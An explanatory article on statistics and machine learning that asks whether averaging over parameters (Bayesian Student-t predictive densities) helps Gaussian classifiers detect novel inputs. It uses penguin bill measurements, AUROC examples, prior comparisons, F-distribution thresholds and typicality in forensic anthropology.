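# Do Bayesian classifiers detect unfamiliar inputs better than plug-in classifiers?

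## What does it mean to integrate out parameters, and how could that reveal a novel input?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Its settings, called parameters, are learned from training data, which are examples with known labels. Because the list is fixed, a classifier may receive inputs that fit none of the labels, and researchers have long looked for ways to make it withhold a label in such cases. One proposal, the Bayesian one, is to average the predictions over all the parameter values that the training data leave plausible, rather than use a single estimate of the parameters.

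*Palmer Archipelago Penguins Data in the palmerpenguins R Package* (Horst, Hill and Gorman, 2022) describes body measurements of 344 Antarctic penguins: 152 Adélies, 68 chinstraps and 124 gentoos. Suppose someone trains a classifier on only the Adélies and chinstraps, using bill length and depth, and then gives it a gentoo. The palmerpenguins web page lists the average bill as 38.8 mm long and 18.3 mm deep for Adélies, 48.8 by 18.4 mm for chinstraps, and 47.5 by 15.0 mm for gentoos. A typical gentoo's bill is therefore about as long as a chinstrap's but much shallower than either species'. The classifier can output one of its two labels, both of which are wrong, or it can abstain, which means giving no label.

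### The Gaussian classifier

A Gaussian classifier treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points. The cloud's density at a point x, written f_k(x) for class k, measures how thickly members of the class cluster there. Two parameters fix the cloud: its mean, and a covariance matrix that records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. The classifier also needs the class shares π_k, the proportion of inputs to expect from each class. Bayes' rule then gives the class probability:

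P(k | x) = π_k f_k(x) / Σ_t π_t f_t(x)

In words, multiply each class's density at x by its share, then divide by the total over all the classes on the list.

Assume, using round figures for illustration, that in both chinstraps and Adélies bill length has a standard deviation of 3 mm and bill depth one of 1.2 mm, and that the two vary independently. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a bill is from a class mean in units of the class's own spread in each direction. A gentoo with an average bill lies 2.9 units from the chinstrap mean and 4.0 from the Adélie mean, so the chinstrap density is about 48 times the Adélie density. Adélies are more common in the training data, which cuts the odds to about 22 to 1, and the classifier gives "chinstrap" a probability of 96%. Yet only about one chinstrap in sixty would lie that far from its own species' mean.

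The arithmetic is correct. Bayes' rule divides by a sum over the listed classes, so the class probabilities add up to one however small the densities are. The 96% is conditional on the bird being an Adélie or a chinstrap.

In *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition*, written for a system that read symbols on maps, Hjort (1986) also starts by assuming that the input belongs to exactly one of the known classes. He then adds a "doubt" option. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, the best rule is to abstain whenever no class probability exceeds 1 − c. With c = 0.1, this rule still labels the gentoo, because its top class probability of 96% exceeds 90%. Hjort therefore includes a separate "outlier" option for inputs from none of the known classes. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of abstaining classifiers, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues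 (2021) call these two kinds of abstention ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection.

### Plugging in and averaging

The true means and covariances are unknown, so a plug-in classifier estimates them from the training data and inserts the estimates into the formulas above without accounting for their uncertainty. Hjort thought statisticians did this rather uncritically. He pointed out that an excellent estimate of the parameters need not give the best estimate of the density.

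The Bayesian alternative begins with a prior, a probability distribution over parameter values before any data arrive. The training data turn it into the posterior, which gives more weight to the values that make the observed examples probable. Write θ for all the parameters together. The density of class k at x is then

p(x | k, data) = ∫ p(x | k, θ) p(θ | data) dθ

For each possible value of the parameters θ, the integral takes the density class k would have at x if that value were the true one, multiplies it by the value's posterior weight, and adds up the results. The total no longer depends on θ, which is why people speak of "integrating out" the parameters. It is called the posterior predictive density. In *Generative, Fully Bayesian, Gaussian, Openset Pattern Classifier*, Brümmer (2013) computes this integral for Gaussian classes and uses the result in Bayes' rule in place of the plug-in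 density.

Suppose a model uses only bill depth, with the standard deviation fixed at 1.2 mm, and the chinstrap mean could be 17.4, 18.4 or 19.4 mm, with weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter. Measuring three birds would leave about that much uncertainty. A plug-in model uses only the 18.4 mm mean, which gives a density of 0.006 per millimetre at a depth of 15.0 mm. The weighted average of the three densities at that depth is 0.014, more than twice as high. At 18.4 mm the plug-in density is higher, 0.33 against 0.28, so averaging has moved probability from the middle of the distribution to its tails.

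When the mean and covariance are both unknown, averaging the density of a Gaussian class over their possible values gives a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails. Hjort describes the plug-in and predictive densities as surfaces with the same peak and the same elliptical contours, with the predictive density slightly more spread out. The two nearly coincide when the training set is large.

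Hjort also proved that, among all rules for choosing a label or "doubt", the one built on the averaged densities has the lowest expected loss when the expectation is taken over both the prior and the data. That is a good reason to average, but the proof assumes that every input comes from one of the listed classes, so it doesn't cover inputs from elsewhere, such as the gentoo.

### Three signals that pass for one

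People often say that a classifier should be "uncertain" about a gentoo. The word covers at least three quantities, and they can come apart.

One is a low density of the input under every class. The gentoo has it: few chinstraps and almost no Adélies look like that.

Another is an unsure class probability. Consider a bird exactly halfway between the two class means. The two densities are equal there, so the class probabilities equal the class shares, and the classifier gives "Adélie" 69%. The bird is still quite ordinary, since a quarter of each species lies at least that far from its own mean. Its label is unsure and its density is unremarkable, the reverse of the gentoo. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses "conflict" for cases like this bird's, with evidence for more than one class, and "ignorance" for regions with no evidence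 for any.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that much of the research on novelty detection mixes these up. A network that separates cats from dogs may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane has a feature that distinguishes the two animals. Classifiers can also be unsure about familiar kinds of input. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, show several objects and could correctly take several labels. Li and colleagues found that image classifiers were much less sure about these photographs than about the rest, even though these photographs come from the same source as the training images.

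The remaining quantity is disagreement, or how much the class probability for the input varies across plausible values of θ. It is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model and which more data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the label that would remain even if the right model were known.

The average alone can't separate the two. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, all values equally likely. Averaging gives heads a probability of one half in both cases. To recover the difference, researchers commonly use entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, with a maximum of 1 bit for two outcomes:

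entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

The average entropy on the right represents the aleatoric part. The mutual information represents the epistemic part, and measures how much knowing either the label or the parameters would tell us about the other. The aleatoric and epistemic parts are 1 bit and 0 bits for the fair coin, and about 0.72 and 0.28 bits for the unknown coin. Mutual information is zero when all plausible parameter values give the same prediction, whatever that prediction is and however strange the input. It also has a meaning unrelated to novelty, because it equals the expected extra logarithmic loss from not knowing the true parameters (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*).

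Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic also depends on the measurements. According to Horst and colleagues, Adélie and chinstrap penguins largely overlap in flipper length and body mass. A classifier given only those two measurements would make uncertain predictions for most of these birds, however many it trained on, and that uncertainty would count as aleatoric. Adding bill length would remove most of it.

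Widening the class densities affects each of the three signals differently, so a result about one can't be assumed to hold for the others.

### What counts as novel, and how to score a detector

A novel input is one from a source or class absent from training. Most of the literature calls it "out-of-distribution", or OOD. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, note that no universal mathematical definition exists, and they use the term for inputs that are improbable or impossible under the distribution of the training inputs. This differs slightly from the everyday meaning, because a chinstrap with an unusually shallow bill is improbable without belonging to a new class, and a gentoo can have a bill typical of a chinstrap. When Horst and colleagues had an algorithm sort all three species into three groups by bill size alone, 6 of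 the 123 gentoos landed in the group that consisted mostly of chinstraps, and any detector that uses only bill size will struggle with those birds.

Near novelty refers to new inputs that closely resemble the training data, and far novelty to those that plainly do not. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) gives standard examples from image recognition. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small colour photographs with different labels, so images from one are near novelty for a classifier trained on the other. A CIFAR photograph is far novelty for a classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For the penguin classifier, a gentoo is near novelty, while a pelican, whose bill is several times as long, would be far novelty.

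A detector scores how unusual each input looks and flags the input if its score passes a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more novel inputs but also raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual summary of performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random novel input as more unusual than a random familiar one, which is 50% if the detector is guessing.

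With few inputs, one can work out the AUROC by hand. Suppose three familiar birds have scores of 1, 2 and 6, and two gentoos have scores of 4 and 9. The gentoo with 9 scores higher than all three familiar birds, and the gentoo with 4 scores higher than two of them. The gentoo therefore scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a gentoo and a familiar bird, which gives an AUROC of 83%. A threshold of 3 would catch both gentoos, with a false-alarm rate of one third. A threshold of 7 would catch only one gentoo but raise no false alarms.

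AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score were squared, the AUROC would still be 83%, but a threshold of 7 would now flag both gentoos and one familiar bird. A change to a classifier can therefore alter how often it abstains at a fixed threshold without changing its AUROC.

Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance, computed on the network's internal features, reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The training task had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats. Li and colleagues also use the term "FPR@95", which is easy to misread, for the share of novel inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. This is the rate of missed novel inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

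### Why averaging might help

Intuitively, a Bayesian classifier could detect unfamiliar inputs because plausible parameter values can disagree about them. A small training set leaves many parameter values plausible. Near the training data, their predictions must roughly match, because values that fit those examples badly get little weight. Farther away, the data don't force the predictions to agree. Suppose that for some distant input, half the plausible values give "chinstrap" a probability of 99% and the other half give it 5%. A plug-in classifier using a value from the first half would output 99%. A Bayesian classifier would average the predictions and output 52%, so it would abstain if its threshold were 90%.

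D'Angelo and Henning point out that this assumes plausible models agree on familiar inputs and disagree on novel ones. Bayesian inference doesn't guarantee that they will. Their counterexample has only two candidate functions, which differ at every input. Once the data have ruled one out, no disagreement remains, even far from every training example.

Real models fall somewhere between that case and the intuitive picture, depending largely on how flexible they are. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a set of points from two classes and a new point to label. If only straight boundaries are allowed, every boundary that fits the data puts the new point in the same class. If curved boundaries are also allowed, some that fit the data put it in the other class. The data and the new point are the same in both cases, so the disagreement comes from the choice of model.

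The amount of training data matters too. *Generative Modelling for Unsupervised Score Calibration* (2013) compares plug-in and averaged versions of a two-class Gaussian model with a single measurement. In the plug-in version, the log ratio of the two class densities is a straight line. Uncertainty about the parameters bends that line significantly only if there are very few training examples or the new input is very far away. Neither condition holds for a gentoo 2.9 units from the chinstrap mean and a classifier trained on 220 birds.

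## Where does the Student-t distribution come from, and how much wider is it?

For a Gaussian class, the average over parameter values has an exact formula, which statisticians have used for classification since the 1960s. In 1964 Seymour Geisser calculated the probability that an observation belongs to each of several Gaussian classes, under various assumptions about their parameters, and applied the method to genetics. Keehn applied the idea to pattern recognition in 1965, with a different prior. Most people continued to plug in parameter estimates. In *Optimal Predictive Linear Discriminants*, Enis and Geisser (1974) complained that the classical argument for this rested almost entirely on intuition.

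### The derivation

Take one class with n training examples of d measurements each. Let x̄ be their mean and S their sample covariance, with n − 1 as the divisor. The steps below follow Murphy (2007), in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*, except that Murphy uses the letter S for the undivided sums. The prior is

p(μ, Σ) ∝ |Σ|^(−(d+1)/2)

where μ is the true mean, Σ the true covariance, and |Σ| the determinant of Σ, a single number that grows with the volume of the class's cloud. This prior gives every possible mean the same weight and adds little information about the covariance. Its total weight is infinite, so it isn't a true probability distribution, but the posterior is one as long as n is greater than d.

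Multiplying the prior by the probability of the training examples gives a posterior with two parts:

- Given Σ, the mean μ is Gaussian, centred on x̄, with covariance Σ/n.
- Σ itself has an inverse-Wishart distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Its density is proportional to |Σ|^(−(n+d)/2) exp(−½ tr[(n − 1) S Σ⁻¹]), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The inverse-Wishart is the standard distribution over covariance matrices. For one-dimensional data, it is a skewed distribution over variances. In *Inferring a Gaussian distribution*, Minka (1998) plots a close relative of this posterior for five data points, and the curve has a long tail toward large variances.

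If we hold Σ fixed and integrate out the mean, the density is still Gaussian, with covariance (1 + 1/n)Σ. A new example deviates from the true mean with covariance Σ, and x̄ deviates from it with covariance Σ/n. These errors are independent, so their covariances add.

That leaves Σ. The product of this Gaussian and the inverse-Wishart posterior again has the inverse-Wishart form, as if the new example were one more piece of training data. The integral over Σ is therefore a known constant, which depends on x as follows:

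p(x | data) ∝ (1 + n D² / (n² − 1))^(−n/2)

Here D is the Mahalanobis distance of x from x̄, computed with S. A Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom and scale matrix T has a density proportional to (1 + q/ν)^(−(ν+d)/2), where q is the squared distance from the centre, computed with T. The degrees of freedom set how heavy the tails are, and fewer means heavier. Matching the two expressions gives

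ν = n − d and T = (1 + 1/n) · (n − 1)/(n − d) · S

### Which step thickens the tails

Only integrating over the covariance produces the Student-t distribution's heavy tails. Murphy describes the t distribution as an infinite sum of Gaussians with different widths, and far from the mean nearly all of the density comes from the widest ones. The plug-in density falls off as exp(−D²/2), while the t density eventually falls off more slowly, as D^(−n).

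Suppose n = 20 and d = 2, and one measurement is five standard deviations from its mean. Integrating out only the mean, with the covariance fixed at S, makes the density there 1.8 times that of the plug-in Gaussian. Integrating out the covariance as well makes it about 110 times the plug-in density.

The factor (n − 1)/(n − d) in the scale also comes from the covariance step. *Accurate Bayesian Data Classification without Hyperparameter Cross-validation* (Sheikh and Coolen, 2017) points out that when d/n is not small, the spreads in a sample covariance matrix estimate the true ones poorly, even though their average is about right. S is too wide in some directions and too narrow in others, and the directions where it is too narrow inflate Mahalanobis distances. With n = 200 and d = 100, a new example of the same class has an average D² of about 204, whereas the plug-in model predicts 100.

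### How much wider

The table compares the t distribution with the plug-in Gaussian. The scale factor multiplies S. The last column gives the t density of a single measurement five standard deviations from its mean, divided by the plug-in density. Using a single measurement makes the comparison across rows fairer than using a fixed Mahalanobis distance. A distance of five is unusually large with two measurements, but with a hundred, even typical members of the class are at a distance of about ten or more.

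| n/d | d | n | Degrees of freedom | Scale factor | Density at 5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.88 | 8,200 × |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2.00 | 2,100 × |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 2.00 | 490 × |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 18 | 1.11 | 110 × |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 90 | 1.11 | 9.9 × |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 1.11 | 3.8 × |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 198 | 1.01 | 2.2 × |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 990 | 1.01 | 1.3 × |
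| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 1.01 | 1.1 × |

Unless n is very small, the scale factor is close to 1/(1 − d/n), so it depends almost entirely on n/d. The shape of the tails depends on n − d, so the last column varies even among rows with the same n/d. With a hundred examples per measurement, little widening of either kind remains. Even the factor of 2.2 multiplies a very small number, because a Gaussian density five standard deviations out is about 1/268,000 of its peak.

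Suppose the spreads assumed earlier had been estimated from the 68 chinstrap penguins. The t distribution then has 66 degrees of freedom and a scale factor of 1.03. At the average gentoo's bill, its density for chinstraps is 22% higher than the plug-in density. If the same estimates had come from only five chinstraps, it would be about three times the plug-in density.

The large density ratios for high d depend on a prior that looks uninformative for the whole covariance matrix but strongly affects each measurement. With n = 200, analysing one measurement on its own gives a t distribution with 199 degrees of freedom, and its density at five standard deviations is only about twice the plug-in density. Adding 99 other measurements to the model raises that ratio to 490, even if they have nothing to do with the first. Because T is a multiple of S, the formula widens every direction by the same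 factor, including directions in which S was accurate.

### Why published formulas differ

Anyone who looks up this result in several places will find several different degrees of freedom. Most versions with a separate covariance for each class come from one family, the normal-inverse-Wishart prior. It has four settings: a guess μ₀ at the mean, a number κ₀ for how many observations that guess is worth, a matrix Λ₀ for the guessed spread, and a number ν₀ for the strength of that guess. Minka's way to read such a prior is as a virtual data set added to the real one. In every case the posterior predictive is a t distribution with

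ν₀ + n − d + 1

degrees of freedom. The derivation above is the limit in which κ₀ and Λ₀ go to zero and ν₀ goes to −1. Minka uses ν₀ = 0 instead, or |Σ|^(−(d+2)/2), which gives n + 1 − d. His notation is a further trap: the last number in his t distribution is n + 1, and one has to subtract d to get the usual degrees of freedom.

Minka argues for this prior because it favours no origin or unit of measurement, and he states that only one distribution meets those conditions. But rescaling the data changes the |Σ|^(−(d+1)/2) prior only by a constant factor, which cancels in the posterior, so his argument doesn't determine which of the two priors to use.

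Bilson and Pustogvar (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Bayesian machine learning modelling of land cover classification*, classify satellite measurements into types of land, using a t distribution with n + 3 degrees of freedom for each class. This corresponds to a different choice of prior, ν₀ = d + 2. The degrees of freedom then don't depend on the number of measurements, d, so the tails don't get heavier as d grows.

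Pooling the covariance changes the count again. If K classes share one covariance matrix, all N training examples help to estimate it. With a flat prior on the class means and the same |Σ|^(−(d+1)/2), the predictive for a class with n examples is a t distribution with

N − K − d + 1 degrees of freedom and scale matrix (1 + 1/n) · (N − K)/(N − K − d + 1) · S_pooled

where S_pooled has N − K as its divisor. Each class mean costs one degree of freedom. Brümmer's pooled model has N + 1 − d in its uninformative limit, because it ties the prior for each class mean to the covariance and so gains back the K degrees of freedom. Minka's prior does the same thing for one class.

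These choices matter when data are scarce. Suppose there are six classes with 20 examples each, and ten measurements per example. We again compare the Student-t with a plug-in Gaussian that has the same covariance estimate, at a point five standard deviations out in one measurement.

| Version | Degrees of freedom | Scale factor | Density at 5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, prior \|Σ\|^(−(d+1)/2) | n − d = 10 | 2.00 | 2,100 × |
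| Separate, Minka | n + 1 − d = 11 | 1.81 | 1,500 × |
| Separate, Bilson and Pustogvar | n + 3 = 23 | 0.90 | 21 × |
| Pooled, prior \|Σ\|^(−(d+1)/2) | N − K − d + 1 = 105 | 1.14 | 11 × |
| Pooled, Brümmer | N + 1 − d = 111 | 1.08 | 6.3 × |

The three separate-covariance versions use the same 20 examples of the class, yet they differ by a factor of 100 in the tail. Bilson and Pustogvar's version is even slightly narrower than the plug-in Gaussian near the mean, because their prior favours variances smaller than the sample variances. The Bayesian width of a class therefore depends on the version used, unless n is much larger than d, when all versions approach the plug-in Gaussian.

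### Is the wider density a better estimate?

Statisticians usually judge a predicted density by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one. This is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true density to the predicted density over new examples from the class. It is zero for a perfect prediction and large when the prediction gives a low density to examples that do occur, as it can when its tails are too thin.

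When each observation is a single measurement, we can calculate the expected loss exactly. With five observations, it is 0.56 for the plug-in Gaussian with the usual variance estimate and 0.22 for the t density with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With fifty, the t density is only slightly better, with a loss of 0.0201 compared with 0.0214 for the plug-in Gaussian.

General theory also favours the t density over plug-in densities. *Improved prediction for a multivariate normal distribution with unknown mean and variance* (Kato, 2009) considers d independent measurements that share one unknown variance σ². Liang and Barron showed in 2004 that the best invariant predictive density in this setting is the Bayesian density under the prior 1/σ, which is a t density with (n − 1)d degrees of freedom. Invariant means that shifting or rescaling the data shifts or rescales the prediction to match. This density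 is also minimax, meaning that no other predictive density has a smaller worst-case expected loss. The usual plug-in densities do worse whatever the true mean and variance are. The result does not depend much on the Gaussian assumption. *On efficient prediction and predictive density estimation for spherically symmetric models* (2018) extends it to other distributions whose density depends only on the distance from a centre, and obtains the same t density.

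Kato's comparison also settles the disagreement with Minka when each observation is a single measurement (d = 1). Kato shows that the prior 1/σ always outperforms the Jeffreys prior, 1/σ^(d+1). When d = 1, these priors give n − 1 and n degrees of freedom respectively, so the version with n − 1, which has heavier tails, performs better. The margin is small, about 0.016 for five observations.

Kato proves that when d is at least three, a shrinkage prior, which pulls the estimated mean towards the origin, gives a lower expected loss than the best invariant density for every true mean and variance. In Kato's simulations the gain was larger with more measurements or fewer observations. George, Liang and Xu (2006), in *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss*, discuss the analogous problem with a known variance, where the best invariant density is Gaussian and shrinkage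 again improves on it.

Two things limit what a classifier's designer can conclude from these theorems. First, Kato's proofs assume that all measurements share one variance, so they don't cover the general covariance matrix in the derivation above. Second, the loss in Kato's proofs, like the one in Hjort's, covers only members of known classes, so it leaves out gentoos.

### Fewer examples than measurements

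The uninformative version exists only if n is greater than d. For example, two birds with two bill measurements each give two points on a plane, and a single line passes through both. The sample has no spread perpendicular to that line, so S has no inverse. The data can't rule out any width in that direction, and neither can an infinitely vague prior. Minka's formula also requires n > d, and he recommends an ordinary conjugate prior, such as the normal-inverse-Wishart, when n is too small. When n is d + 1 or d + 2, the distribution exists but has infinite variance.

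Pooling relaxes the condition to N − K ≥ d. Six classes with five examples each would be enough for ten measurements, though no class has enough by itself. Pooling assumes that all classes have the same spread.

The alternative is an informative prior, which sets the width wherever the data don't determine it. Researchers have chosen this prior in several ways. Bilson and Pustogvar add a fraction of each measurement's sample variance. *Bayesian Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (Srivastava, Gupta and Frigyik, 2007) centres the prior on a coarse estimate of the covariance from the training data, and reports accuracy that matches or beats that of standard regularized classifiers. Sheikh and Coolen, who focus on medical studies with few patients and many measurements per patient, choose the prior settings that make the training data most probable after averaging over all parameters.

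Modern image classifiers often fall in this regime because people apply Gaussian models to hundreds of a network's internal features. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) uses a normal-inverse-Wishart prior centred on the average covariance within classes, Σ₀. The expected covariance of a class is then roughly a weighted average of Σ₀, with weight ν₀ − d − 1, and the class's own sample covariance, with weight n. In a direction where the class's samples have no spread, all the width comes from Σ₀. As ν₀ goes to infinity, the covariance of every class approaches Σ₀.

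Linderman and colleagues set ν₀ from the data, but found that their model with a full covariance matrix for each class still overfitted on ImageNet, with 768 features. Its AUROC on near novelty was 70.7%, against 79.3% for the version with one shared covariance matrix. They suspected that a single number, ν₀, is too crude to describe how far to trust the prior in hundreds of directions.

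## Does the wider distribution change which inputs look unusual?

For a single Gaussian class, the wider Student-t density and the plug-in density rank inputs in the same order, from most ordinary to most unusual, so detectors built on them have the same AUROC. Averaging over the parameters does change the threshold at which an input counts as unusual, and the change is large when training data are scarce.

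### Why the order stays the same

For a class with n training examples of d measurements each, the two densities at a Mahalanobis distance D from the sample mean are

plug-in: a · exp(−D²/2)

Student-t: b · (1 + n D² / (n² − 1))^(−n/2)

where a and b are the same for every input. Both expressions fall whenever D² rises, so the input farther from the mean has the lower density under both models. The AUROC is therefore equal too. In fact, for any threshold on one density there is a threshold on the other that flags exactly the same inputs.

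This argument doesn't depend on where the inputs come from. It holds for near and far novelty, for each training set separately, and even if the class isn't Gaussian.

Suppose someone has measured the bills of only five chinstraps, and two new birds lie at distances of 2 and 3 from the mean. The plug-in density falls by a factor of 12 from the nearer bird to the farther one, and the Student-t density falls by a factor of 3. The Student-t's heavy tails shrink the gap, but the farther bird still has the lower density.

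With several classes, a common score is the density under the nearest class. If K classes share one pooled covariance matrix and each has n of the N training examples, the Student-t density of class k is

c · (1 + D_k² / ((1 + 1/n)(N − K)))^(−(N − K + 1)/2)

with the same c for every class. The class with the highest density is then the one at the smallest distance, as in the plug-in model, and the density there depends only on that distance. The order is again identical.

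### What changes is the threshold

If the true mean and covariance were known, D² for a new member of the class would follow a chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of d squared standard Gaussian variables. A plug-in model assumes this distribution. With estimated parameters, however, distances to new members tend to be larger. For Gaussian data, the exact result is

D² · n(n − d) / (d(n² − 1)) ~ F(d, n − d)

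where the F distribution describes the ratio of two independent averages of squared standard Gaussians, the first over d of them and the second over n − d.

Take ten measurements and 30 training examples, and aim for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The chi-squared distribution puts the cut-off at D² = 18.3. The F distribution puts it at 35.2. A plug-in detector with the lower cut-off would wrongly flag about 34% of familiar inputs, nearly seven times as many as intended. The error shrinks slowly as the training set grows:

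| Training examples (d = 10) | Correct 5% cut-off for D² | False alarms at the plug-in cut-off of 18.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59.4 | 55% |
| 30 | 35.2 | 34% |
| 100 | 21.5 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 18.6 | 5.4% |

The higher cut-off also lets more novel inputs through. Suppose the novel inputs have the same mean as the class but twice its standard deviation in every direction. With 30 training examples, the plug-in cut-off catches 97% of the novel inputs and the correct cut-off catches 79%. Either model could match the other's result by moving its threshold, so this difference is not evidence that one is the better detector.

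The penguins show the same trade-off. If the parameters were known exactly, 1.6% of chinstraps would lie at least as far from the chinstrap mean as an average gentoo does. With parameters estimated from 68 chinstraps, the figure would be 2.3%, and a detector with a 5% threshold would still flag the gentoo. With only five chinstraps, it would be 22%, and the detector would not flag the gentoo. To keep false alarms to 5% with five birds, a detector can flag only bills at least 5.5 units from the mean.

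The Bayesian model gives the F distribution automatically under the prior |Σ|^(−(d+1)/2), where the predictive probability of lying at least as far out as D is exactly the F tail probability. Other priors come close. In the example with 30 training examples, Minka's prior would put the cut-off at 33.1, for a true false-alarm rate of 6.3%. But the F result can also be derived without a prior, as a form of Hotelling's T² test, which is standard in non-Bayesian statistics.

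A detector doesn't need either derivation if it has familiar examples to spare. Its designer can hold some out, measure their distances and choose a threshold that 95% of them fall within. This corrects the plug-in false-alarm rate without any integration, and it works for classes that aren't Gaussian. However, it leaves fewer examples for fitting the class. Flagging every input that is farther out than all of 19 held-out examples gives a false-alarm rate of 5% on average, but taking 19 from a class of 30 leaves 11 to estimate a covariance matrix of ten measurements, which is barely enough. The F threshold uses all 30, so it is most useful for small classes that are close to Gaussian.

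### Skulls that may belong to no group

Physical anthropologists have used such thresholds for decades. Many compare an unidentified skull's measurements with those of several reference groups, and the skull may belong to none of them. (Anthropologists dispute whether to sort human remains by ancestry, but the statistical problem is the same for any set of groups.) *Population affinity estimation in forensic anthropology* describes Fordisc, a widely used program that draws on a databank of more than 16,000 individuals. The reference data are largely North American, so a person from elsewhere may well have no matching group.

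Researchers therefore also calculate the skull's typicality for each group, which is the probability that a random member of the group would lie at least as far from the group's mean as the skull does. Atypicality is one minus that probability. In *Of Typicality and Predictive Distributions in Discriminant Function Analysis*, Konigsberg and Frankenberg (2018) use the F formula given above for a skull from outside the reference sample. They warn against using similar-looking formulas meant for testing whether a skull already in the reference sample is an outlier. Such a skull has pulled the mean and covariance towards itself, so its distance follows a different distribution. Konigsberg and two colleagues had used a less suitable formula in 2009.

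To check the F formula, Konigsberg and Frankenberg simulated a million distances, each based on eight measurements, for each of two sample sizes, 109 and 20. The F curve fitted both, and the chi-squared curve fitted the larger sample better than the smaller. They measured distances from the true mean rather than the sample mean, so the simulation tested the correction for the covariance but not the factor of 1 + 1/n. With 20 skulls, that factor changes D² by 5%, which is easy to miss on a plot. The covariance correction matters far more. For a group of 20 skulls, a 5% threshold taken from the chi-squared distribution would reject about 39% of the group's own members.

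In practice, researchers often check typicality before using the class probability. Drake, Coquerelle and Colombeau (2015), in *3D morphometric analysis of fossil canid skulls contradicts the suggested domestication*, re-examined two fossil skulls that other researchers had identified as early dogs. They ignored the class probability if the typicality was 0.05 or lower, treating the animal as belonging to neither reference group. Both fossils had typicalities above 0.05, and the classifier labelled them wolves.

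Thresholds vary widely between studies. *Diversity aboard a Tudor warship*, on the crew of the Mary Rose, cites one source that accepts any typicality above 0.05 and an archaeological study that dropped skulls with typicalities below 0.7. One of the crew had a typicality of 0.352 for his closest group, so he would pass the first threshold but not the second. If typicalities are accurate, a threshold of 0.7 discards 70% of a group's genuine members.

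A low typicality doesn't show that the label is wrong. Michael, Blatt and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of a decedent in a 103-year-old homicide case using forensic anthropology*, analysed a headless body from a cave in Idaho. From 33 measurements of its bones, Fordisc gave "White male" a probability of 0.919, with a typicality of at most 0.01. The label agreed with the hair preserved on the body. Genetic genealogy later identified the body as that of a man murdered in 1916. The reference groups were modern, which may be one reason he looked atypical.

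Konigsberg and Frankenberg have a more basic objection to typicality. The reference groups usually consist of people without mixed ancestry, so someone descended from two of the groups can be atypical of both, even though both are in the data. They illustrate this with the two most distant of 29 samples, the Buriat of Siberia and the Easter Islanders. They blended the two averages into an artificial skull, 44% Buriat and 56% Easter Islander, which had equal class probabilities. Its typicality was far below 0.0001 for both groups. The same was true of a real Zulu skull, which came from neither group, so typicality doesn't distinguish a mixture of the two groups from a skull from outside them. Mixed ancestry may also explain the result for one of Drake and colleagues' fossils, a Neolithic dog whose typicality contradicted its label in 6.3% of their resampled analyses. They suggest that it may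 have been a hybrid.

As a remedy, Konigsberg and Frankenberg simulate 10,000 skulls from a mixture of the two groups and ask how central the unknown skull is among them. They measure this with Tukey's half-space depth, which is the smallest number of simulated skulls that a flat boundary through the unknown skull's point can leave on one side. The depth was 3,777 for the blended skull and 0 for the Zulu skull.

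They present this as a fully Bayesian analysis, but they say their predictive distribution ignores the uncertainty in the parameters, which makes it a plug-in model. The change from density to depth separates the two skulls. The mixture has very few skulls midway between its two peaks, so the blended skull would still look unusual by density, but by depth it is near the centre. Depth makes sense for ancestry, because people can have parents from both groups. It would be a poor choice where the space between two classes should be empty, because a novel input that fell there would look familiar.

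### When the order does change

The equal-ranking proof needs every class to have the same curve relating density to distance. Classes of different sizes with separate covariance matrices have different curves, so the ranking can change. In *Statistical uncertainties in posterior probabilities*, Ambergen (1993) compared a skull from Border Cave in South Africa with eight groups of modern African skulls, using 11 measurements. The nearest group was the 55 Zulu men, at a distance of 6.1, followed by the 41 San men ("Bushmen" in the data), at 6.5. With these distances, the F formula gives the skull a typicality of about 1.0% for the Zulu group and 1.4% for the San group. The order reverses because a smaller sample leaves more doubt about how far the group extends.

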